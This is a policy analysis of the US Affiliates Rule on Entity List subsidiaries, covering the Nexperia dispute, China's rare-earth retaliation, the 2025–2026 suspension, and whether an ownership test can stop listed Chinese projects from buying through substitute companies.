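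Evidence also emerged of a serious conflict inside Nexperia unrelated to American law. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) describes court papers showing that Zhang had ordered the company to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his businesses, though it needed only about a third of them. The judges thought this "bordered on recklessness". Zhang and his European managers had been at odds since 2023, when they began planning to bring in a Western shareholder and an independent supervisory board.

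But the same court papers show that the Dutch government had been discussing the coming rule with the Americans since June. At a meeting on 12 June, US officials said it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that an exemption from the rule would probably require this. Orrick attributes the warning to BIS, while DutchNews, quoting the minutes, attributes it to the State Department's bureau of international security and nonproliferation. The minutes are the better evidence, and the State Department has a vote on exemptions in any case.

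Orrick also reports that the Dutch government told the court it had been preparing the order "in advance of" the rule. This could mean that officials were getting ready for the rule, or only that they had started work before it came out. The minister's timeline supports the second reading, but the first remains possible because the ministry had known about the rule for months.

The strongest evidence linking the rule to the dispute is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's February 2026 ruling. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* summarises signs that the suspended director had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting his colleagues. Nexperia stopped keeping to its agreements with the ministry, and European managers lost some of their powers and learned that they would be dismissed. Given the June warning, the "upcoming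 sanctions" were probably the Affiliates Rule. If so, the prospect of the rule helped cause the conduct that the minister later gave as his reason for acting.

The rule therefore seems to have contributed to the dispute before it was in force. It gave the Dutch a reason to want Zhang replaced, and it may have given Zhang a reason to move assets out of their reach. The documents do not show that Washington ordered the intervention, and the fight over who should control Nexperia had already lasted about two years.

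The government was more involved in the court case than its first statements implied. Karremans had stressed that the directors' petition was separate from his order. In a further letter in December, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he confirmed that the state had supported the directors' requests because the measures they wanted would also reduce the threat to chip supplies. The court maintains that the minister's order played no role in its February decision.

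### Nexperia since the order

China responded on 4 October 2025 by requiring export licences for everything that Nexperia's Chinese sites supplied. Press reports called this a ban. The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs pointed out that it was a licence requirement, though slow and uncertain licensing had much the same effect at first. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), his letter of 19 November, reported chip shortages among Nexperia's customers and production stoppages at some of them. The Chinese measure caused these shortages directly, while the American rule was at most an indirect cause.

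Karremans suspended his order the same day, after China began approving exports again. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. A member of the small Volt party complained in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the minister had driven at full throttle but forgotten to update his navigation, though the member accepted that he had needed to intervene.

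The suspension did not reunite the company. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal described a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and its European and South-East Asian ones, and the two sides have been suing each other in both countries:

- **May 2026.** Wingtech disclosed a lawsuit in Guangdong under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps to enforce discriminatory foreign measures against them. It wants about 8 billion yuan ($1.18 billion). If the defendants cannot get the Dutch measures lifted, it also wants Nexperia's subsidiaries for nothing.
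- **September 2026.** Wingtech announced that a court in Dongguan had ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, as Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports. The court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries.
- **Early November 2026.** Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies had built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech rejected the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).
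- **11 November 2026.** The Enterprise Chamber ordered further measures to protect Nexperia from interference by Wingtech (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026)). Wingtech must withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

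The officials the court put in charge are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

The size of that stake could determine whether Nexperia can buy American goods. The court explains that Yuching still owns the shares, although it has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The Affiliates Rule is based on ownership, so if it returned it would presumably restrict Nexperia again, even though the listed owner can no longer direct the parent company. The temporary licence has expired, so the European factories would no longer have the protection they had in 2025. Selling shares to unrestricted investors would free Nexperia from the rule only if it left Wingtech with less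 than half.

### China's own fifty-percent test

China's commerce ministry condemned the Affiliates Rule as soon as it appeared, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. It promised to take whatever measures were necessary to protect Chinese companies.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China issued six export-control notices. They covered certain rare-earth products and technology, superhard materials, and products and technology for lithium batteries and their anodes, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). China does most of the world's rare-earth refining, so manufacturers elsewhere could not easily switch suppliers.

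Notice 61 had the widest reach. It required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value or if their production used Chinese rare-earth technology. American law already used both kinds of test, but its value threshold for goods going to China is generally 25 percent.

The notice also said that China would in principle refuse licences for exports to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more. For example, a Japanese factory that made magnets with Chinese rare earths would have had to apply to Beijing to sell them to a firm half owned by a listed American defence contractor, and could have expected a refusal. Unlike BIS, China did not specify that several listed owners' stakes should be added together.

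China said it would review applications case by case if the goods were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. The reviews could have given it influence over factories in Taiwan or South Korea that had no Chinese owner.

On 12 October China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had introduced a series of new restrictions since the two sides met in Madrid in September, and it singled out the American rule extending controls to affiliates. The rule probably affected when China acted, and perhaps how it worded the ownership test, but it is unlikely to be the reason China had such controls ready. Six technical notices would be hard to write in ten days, and China had been licensing exports of several rare earths since April.

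President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, and the White House published a summary of their agreement on 1 November. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and US port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and to halve a 20 percent tariff it had linked to fentanyl. China agreed to suspend the October controls, buy American soybeans and let Nexperia's factories in China resume shipping chips.

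The export-control parts of the truce have since been extended:

| Suspended measure | Country | Current end of the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| The Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| The six notices of 9 October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| A ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Trade and investment bans on certain American companies on China's "unreliable entity list" | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
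| A near-ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | China | 27 January 2027 |

China keeps some control under the suspensions in the third and fourth rows. Exporters must still apply before they send dual-use goods to the 16 entities (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). Chinese companies must also apply to deal with the firms in the fourth row (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). China also kept other mineral controls that the suspension never covered.

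The American concession was broader than a deal with China required. The Federal Register (2025) notice states that BIS suspended "all changes" the Affiliates Rule had made, for every country. Half-owned subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian companies therefore benefited too, unless another restriction applied to them. BIS gave no reason for the broader suspension. It may have been that suspending the rule for China alone would have been awkward, because the rule adds together the stakes of owners from different countries.

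### A rule that returns by itself

BIS stayed the Affiliates Rule rather than repealing it, so the amendments still exist but have no effect for a fixed time. The November 2025 notice included instructions for restoring each provision a year later. If BIS had done nothing more, the whole rule would have returned on 10 November 2026.

The concession lapses unless officials act to extend it, which gives the United States some leverage. It also leaves companies unsure whether the rule will take effect again. BIS filed the extension for public inspection on the afternoon of Thursday 5 November 2026, and the suspension was due to end the following Monday. Exporters had two working days' notice that they would not have to trace the owners of their foreign customers.

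The new end date is slightly unclear because BIS wrote in one place that the suspension lasts "through" 10 January 2027 and in another "until" that date. A cautious exporter would be ready to comply on Sunday the 10th.

The two-month extensions followed trade talks between the two governments in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said its extensions implemented what the two sides had agreed in the eighth round of consultations. BIS mentioned neither the talks nor China in its notice.

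*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reports that China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium and the other metals on 24 November. By then the United States had issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and BIS had filed the Megaspeed listing the day before. Beijing kept this part of the truce despite both steps, although it may have made its decision before the listing. China's suspension will end 17 days after the American one, so China will be able to see what BIS does before its own suspension ends.

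BIS has not yet acted on public comments on the Affiliates Rule. It deferred them to later rulemaking in both suspension notices. In the first notice, it also promised to keep evaluating the security interests at stake with unlisted affiliates, but the second contains no findings from that evaluation. If the rule returns in January with the same text, exporters will face the same gaps and inconsistencies they complained about in 2025.

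### A security rule as a concession

BIS had justified the Affiliates Rule by citing the risk of diversion, and the Busan trade deal did not remove that risk. Critics of the suspension can reasonably ask why the government gave up a protection it had just called necessary.

One objection is that by 10 January 2027 listed groups will have had fourteen months to prepare since the suspension began. Some companies don't need that long. Sugon sold its stake in Suma within about a month of its listing, and Sulzer reduced Vekselberg's stake within days. The extra time is more useful to state groups that need official approval for transfers, and to joint ventures whose partners have to agree. Affiliates can also use the suspension to stock up on spare parts and older machines that need no licence while the rule is off. There is little public evidence on how many companies have restructured their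 ownership or stockpiled.

Another objection is that the rule has lost force as a threat. China found that controls on rare earths could get an American security rule suspended within weeks, and it may use them again. Suppliers and investors may also come to expect BIS to keep extending the suspension.

These objections partly conflict. A group that expects the rule to return has a reason to restructure now, while one that thinks BIS will never enforce it does not. Restructuring would be a sign that companies still took the threat seriously. The short extension may be worse than a long one in this respect, because the rule could soon return but restricts no one in the meantime.

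Defenders of the suspension can point to the relief the United States received from Notice 61, which could have let Beijing interfere with the supply of cars, weapons and chipmaking machines worldwide. The notice's provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. The Affiliates Rule was new, hard to apply and easy to avoid by selling shares, so giving it up for a year could well have been a good exchange.

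How good the deal was for the United States depends on what China would have done without the rule. If the rule provoked the October notices, the United States suspended it mainly to undo the retaliation it had caused. If China would have issued the notices anyway, the rule gave American negotiators something they could concede without losing much. China's long preparation makes the second plausible, but its complaints about the rule suggest the first is at least partly true.

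The defenders also argue that BIS lost only the automatic part of its powers and could still name any affiliate that worried it. This is a good argument only if BIS was willing to use that power during the truce.

### The listings that did not come

Koren and Spicher found a gap in new listings from October 2025 to late June 2026. The gap covered most of the first year in which naming companies was supposed to replace the Affiliates Rule.

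There is evidence that trade policy was a reason. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, before the rule existed, that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China during trade talks. BIS still listed more than 20 Chinese companies that September, so this was not a complete freeze. Trump later said, during the row over Megaspeed, that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. This is telling because Trump made the deal and meant the remark as praise.

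The truce may not explain the whole gap. The government shutdown accounts for the first few weeks, and BIS had lost almost a fifth of its staff. BIS also stopped listing companies from other countries, which a promise to China alone would not have required. Too few staff or too little interest could explain that. But none of these explanations helps the defenders' argument, since a power that BIS does not use is a poor substitute, whatever the reason.

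BIS could still relieve a company quickly. One Chinese entity came off the Entity List around the time the suspension began, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). The case involved the electronics distributor Arrow Electronics, which had BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action.

BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, which shows that it can list companies during the truce. This is only a partial test, because the seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS acted after months of public pressure. A better test would be whether BIS lists the subsidiaries of a large company in mainland China, such as a chipmaker, during talks with Beijing.

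Some senators want to speed up listings through a bill, S. 4840. The existing procedure is already quick when the agencies want it to be, as the Sophgo listing showed, so speeding it up would not be enough to solve the problem. The long delays came before a proposal reached a vote, or while Commerce was deciding whether to publish. To prevent them, a law would have to set deadlines for both starting and finishing the process, and let another agency force a decision when Commerce did not want one. Even then, a President who wanted to protect a trade deal could tell all the agencies to vote no.

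## Can a rule based on ownership stop a project from changing companies?

For the Affiliates Rule to stop a targeted project from buying through another company, six things have to be true:

- The project needs goods that fall under US jurisdiction.
- Listed companies own at least half of the companies that buy in their place.
- Sellers can find out about that ownership.
- Companies that the listed ones do not own are slower, dearer or less reliable as substitutes.
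- The authorities catch violations.
- The rule stays in force.

BIS did not present its reasoning this way, and the rule can still make substitution harder even if some of these premises are only partly true.

### The need for American goods

Chinese companies have found American goods hard to replace in the short run. In 2007 the United States began requiring licences for certain products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported these products with companies that had imported only similar products that BIS dropped from its draft list. The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell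 by 55.4 percent, so suppliers in other countries did not make up the loss.

This dependence can shrink. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1 percent, and their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications related to the controlled products. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that companies on BIS's lists also formed new ties with Chinese suppliers, while their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Investors seem to expect this. According to *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, around the time a company was blacklisted, shares in its Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 percent and shares in its American suppliers lost 2.93 percent.

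A project that rents computing power needs no American goods of its own, so the rule does not affect it at all.

### Who owns the substitutes, and whether sellers can tell

In *China and the U.S. Entity List*, Barboza (2020) cites a former Commerce Department official who said that a listed firm could rename itself and reopen across the street. Barboza found no evidence that the state electronics group CETC had tried this. Renaming alone would not free a listed company, but a new company could also have new shareholders, which might put it outside a rule based on ownership.

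The premise that substitute companies are majority-owned by blacklisted ones does not fit the best-documented cases well. Inspur Group owned only about a third of Inspur Electronic, and Sugon owned 30 percent of Suma before selling the stake. Nobody has publicly identified a blacklisted majority owner of Nettrix, Sophgo or Megaspeed. These cases are probably not typical, because reporters have more reason to investigate a mysterious company than an ordinary subsidiary. Still, blacklisted owners can cut their stakes below 50 percent within weeks, so the premise is likely to hold less often once the rule is in force.

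Sellers often cannot trace a buyer's owners, but some avoid risky customers anyway. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of supplier relationships to follow American suppliers for three years before and after BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers. They compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China. The affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer relationships with Chinese companies.

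The suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on, or that BIS would restrict them next. Such caution can make buying harder for a company like Nettrix, which no ownership test would cover, but it also hurts Chinese companies with no connection to a listed one. The database records business relationships, so it would miss goods that reached a project through an unknown reseller.

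Sellers who do want to trace owners may get little help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that BIS is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* found nothing in BIS's latest budget statement about expanding guidance or outreach.

### A model of substitution

A simple model illustrates how a project's access depends on timing. Suppose the project uses one substitute company at a time. Each substitute can buy for T months before BIS restricts it, and its replacement starts buying S months later. The project then has access for T/(T+S) of the time.

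BIS listed Inspur Electronic 24 months after Inspur Group. If T is 24 months and we assume S is 2 months, the project has access for 24/26 of the time, or about 92 percent. The table shows the results for other values of T and S.

| Substitute | T (months) | S (months) | Time with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted subsidiary, without the Affiliates Rule | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| The same, if BIS lists subsidiaries faster | 6 | 2 | 75% |
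| A majority-owned foreign company, with the rule in force | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A company no listed company owns, with or without the rule | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| The same, if it takes longer to arrange | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| The same, if it takes a year to arrange | 24 | 12 | 67% |

The T of 24 months comes from a single case, and BIS has sometimes been much faster. Crosignani and colleagues note that BIS often adds more of a listed company's subsidiaries within a few months. It was slower with Nettrix, which Qin founded six months after BIS listed Sugon and which traded for 63 months before its own listing. If Nettrix had been buying for Sugon's project, which it denies, the project would have had access for 63 of the 69 months between the two listings, or 91 percent.

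The Affiliates Rule cuts T to almost zero for a majority-owned foreign company, because the restrictions apply as soon as listed companies own half of it. T stays slightly above zero because a seller may miss the listed owner and ship anyway. For a company that listed companies do not own, the rule leaves T unchanged.

A project can choose its substitutes, so the rule's effect is how much worse it makes the project's best option. If an independent company can start buying as quickly as a subsidiary, the rule has no effect. If arranging an independent company takes six months instead of two, access falls from 92 percent to 80 percent.

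The rule might also help indirectly. BIS expects to write fewer rules naming subsidiaries, and its staff could use the time this saves to find independent substitutes, which would shorten T for those too. But this requires BIS to keep listing companies, because a substitute can keep buying during a pause like the one that began in October 2025.

The gaps disappear if the project prepares the next substitute before it loses the current one. Even without that, two substitutes are much safer than one. If each has access for 92 percent of the time and their gaps fall at random, both are cut off for only about 0.6 percent of the time, or two days a year. But the gaps would not be random, because BIS often lists related companies together. It listed Suma, Nettrix and six Inspur companies in the same month, so the backup has to be a company that BIS has not connected with the others.

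### What the model leaves out

A project that still has access to chips may pay more for them or get fewer. If an intermediary adds 25 percent to the price, the same budget buys a fifth fewer chips. A new company may also be allowed to buy chips but unable to get large orders filled, because suppliers prefer customers with a track record. Nettrix overcame this problem within three years.

The model also treats every month without access as equally harmful. A server bought in a month with access keeps working in the months without it, so an AI developer with 92 percent access might notice no interruption. A chip plant might have to stop within two months if a machine broke down and nobody could supply the part or send an engineer. To keep running, it would need spare parts in stock and staff able to fit them.

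An independent company is also harder to trust than a subsidiary, because a parent can order its subsidiary to hand over a machine, while an independent company could keep it, raise the price or sell it to someone else. The project could not realistically ask an American court to enforce a secret agreement to evade American law. Ties through former colleagues and shared investors reduce this risk, which may be one reason they appear so often in these cases. There is little public evidence of how much more an independent substitute costs, so the assumption that it is slower or more expensive is plausible but mostly untested.

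Finally, the model assumes that suppliers will sell to any company they legally can, but some will refuse a doubtful customer because they fear a penalty.

### A few thousand chips and a large cluster

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which fit into 256 eight-chip servers. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted chips at about $30,000 each. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $62 million. Several resellers could buy them in batches of a normal size for a server business. The buyer's main problem is hiding where the chips go.

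C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 440 chips at the same price. It believes its findings almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available records.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. At 700 watts each, the maximum for Nvidia's H200, the chips alone would need 70 megawatts. Nobody could hide an order or a building of that size from the chip supplier and the electricity company. The project's backers would have to hide who is paying and who will use the machines, which they could do through opaque shareholdings or a rental contract. Trade records showed Megaspeed's imports, but its ultimate owners remained unclear.

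Inspectors have a better chance of stopping a large cluster than a small quantity of machines, because they can question the buyer before most of the machines arrive. For small quantities, they have to follow the goods through resellers. In either case, an ownership test helps only if a blacklisted company holds the buyer's shares.

### What economists have measured

Several economists have studied what happens to Chinese companies after BIS lists them, but none of the studies here isolates substitution. They also use data from before September 2025, so they do not measure the effects of the Affiliates Rule.

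*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) provides the broadest financial evidence. It starts with 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List and uses the 149 companies with enough financial data between 2012 and 2024. It compares their accounts before and after listing with those of companies in the same industries that were not on the list. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The loss of revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth.

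Blacklisting had no measurable effect on the companies' solvency, which suggests that they shrank without going bankrupt. But the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after blacklisting, so any that closed quickly are missing.

Albertson and colleagues conclude that listed companies have limited ways to get round the loss of American supplies. Even if that is true, their projects could continue at other companies. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not show whether listed companies create new, related ones. When employees left Sugon for Nettrix, Sugon's accounts would have shown only a fall in employment, even if the same engineers were still designing servers. If a successor like Nettrix were among the unlisted companies in the comparison, its growth would also make the harm to listed companies look slightly larger than it was.

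*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of sanctions on research output. It covered about 28,000 Chinese companies with patents and counted 182 of them as sanctioned. Patent applications by sanctioned companies fell by 9.9 percent compared with similar companies, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The study counted a listed company's affiliates as sanctioned too, so its results cannot show whether research moved from a listed company to an unlisted sister company.

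He and Lyu (2025) addressed the question more directly. According to Albertson and colleagues, they found that innovation increased at companies indirectly affected by the listing of another firm in the same business group. This may reflect substitution, if some groups moved research to companies that could still buy American tools. But the sister companies may instead have worked harder to replace American parts.

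The studies of research spending disagree:

- Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after listing, with little or negative effect on innovation output.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used matched companies from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either research spending or intensity.
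- Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also matched companies but found that listing stimulated innovation.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so if a company's sales halve and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity doubles.

The study of the 2007 rule has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues followed companies that had imported the products before the rule, so their affected group would not have included a new company created to import them afterwards. To isolate substitution, a study would have to follow managers, engineers and orders from one company to the next.

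### Staff, inspections and fines

BIS has grown, but it is still small for the number of companies it oversees. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and its funding roughly doubled. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. It has since lost almost a fifth of its staff, though it has also hired more enforcement officers.

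BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and 25 by the time of its latest budget request. Their duties include end-use checks, which test whether the buyer is genuine and still has the goods. According to a bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, BIS carried out over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year. At that rate, visiting each of the estimated 20,000 companies that the Affiliates Rule newly covered in China would take about 14 years. BIS would choose the most suspicious companies, but it would first have to identify them.

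End-use checks can catch what an ownership test misses. An inspector may find an empty office or missing servers, whoever owns the company. If BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List, as Crosignani and colleagues explain. But an inspector is less likely to discover a secret agreement to share what engineers learn from a machine that is where it should be.

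For the 2027 fiscal year, BIS asked for $450 million, up from $235 million, to pay for more staff, including 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad (Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). Mondaq describes 1,077 positions as additional, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 as the number BIS is seeking, without saying they are additional. The figure is more plausible as a total, given BIS's size in 2024. BIS may not receive the full amount it requested. It had asked for $303 million for 2026.

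BIS can fine a seller up to twice the value of an unlawful sale or about $374,000 per violation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of $1 million (*Export Controls Without Borders*, 2026). In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million and generated $192 million in penalties, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). He may well be right, but the revenue does not show what share of violations BIS catches, because a few large cases could account for most of it.

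In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the head of BIS called penalties before the Trump administration "anemic". CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are now rising, but Peters, a BIS enforcement official, still considers the legal maximum too small to deter people.

Whether a fine deters unlawful sales depends heavily on the chance of being caught. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 30 percent of the price on an unlawful sale and would be fined twice the price if caught. On average, the sale is profitable if the chance of a fine is below roughly 15 percent. A large American manufacturer also risks prosecution and the loss of its export privileges, so a much smaller chance may be enough to deter it. A shell company in Hong Kong can close before anyone collects the fine, so even a higher chance may not deter it.

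### A rule has to be in force

The Affiliates Rule has been in force for only about a tenth of the time since BIS issued it, because of the suspension.

A control can also weaken when BIS abandons another control that it depends on. The foundry due diligence rule, BIS's response to Sophgo, depended partly on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that requirement, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in July 2026 that foundries could therefore again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). BIS tightened the foundry rules in November 2026, about 18 months after announcing the rescission.

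In the same November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that countries that tolerate evasion of its new restrictions could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This could partly make up for BIS's shortage of inspectors if governments in places like Malaysia and Singapore respond by checking more buyers themselves.

### The case that raising costs is enough

A government can slow a project without stopping every purchase. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". On this view, the important measure is how far the project falls behind its competitors. A project that pays more for each chip, waits months for each new supplier and cannot get its machines serviced will fall further behind even if it never loses access completely.

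The Affiliates Rule adds to these costs because it removes the easiest substitutes, a listed company's own subsidiaries. A listed company can direct its subsidiaries, share staff with them and plan years ahead. If it has to rely on an independent company instead, it gives up some of that control, and BIS may list the new supplier at any time. The losses that Albertson and colleagues measured grew over five years, which suggests that listed companies did not find a cheap way to restore their businesses. The rule also takes BIS little effort, because it restricts new subsidiaries without a committee vote on each one.

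CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a defence of export controls, says that controls are effective only if they also block suppliers outside the United States. Otherwise, foreign competitors will take the sales and China will reach the frontier faster. The Affiliates Rule cannot block those suppliers' goods when they are outside US jurisdiction.

### The case that it is not enough

Some projects need to succeed only once. A developer keeps a trained model even if BIS later cuts off its chip supplier, and engineers who have learned a new production process still know how to run it. Sophgo's orders show how much one independent substitute can obtain. Heim estimates that nearly three million chips of the matching design probably reached Huawei, and listing Sophgo did not recover them.

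The costs may also fall on the wrong companies. A state-funded project can pay a high premium for chips it needs, while a half-owned joint venture making ordinary car parts may lose its American suppliers. American companies suffer too. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that export controls reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion in total, or $857 million on average.

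Over time, higher costs can weaken the controls. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the restrictions have caused difficulties for China but have also accelerated its push for self-sufficiency. The surge in related patents among Chinese suppliers after 2007 supports this, although a patent application does not prove that a company can make a competitive product. If Chinese suppliers do catch up, a project will no longer need a substitute company to buy American goods.

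The case for raising costs is stronger for a chip plant than for an AI developer. A chip plant needs parts and servicing for years and could lose a great deal from a short interruption, while an AI developer can train a valuable model after one large purchase. The headquarters test already requires a licence for that purchase.
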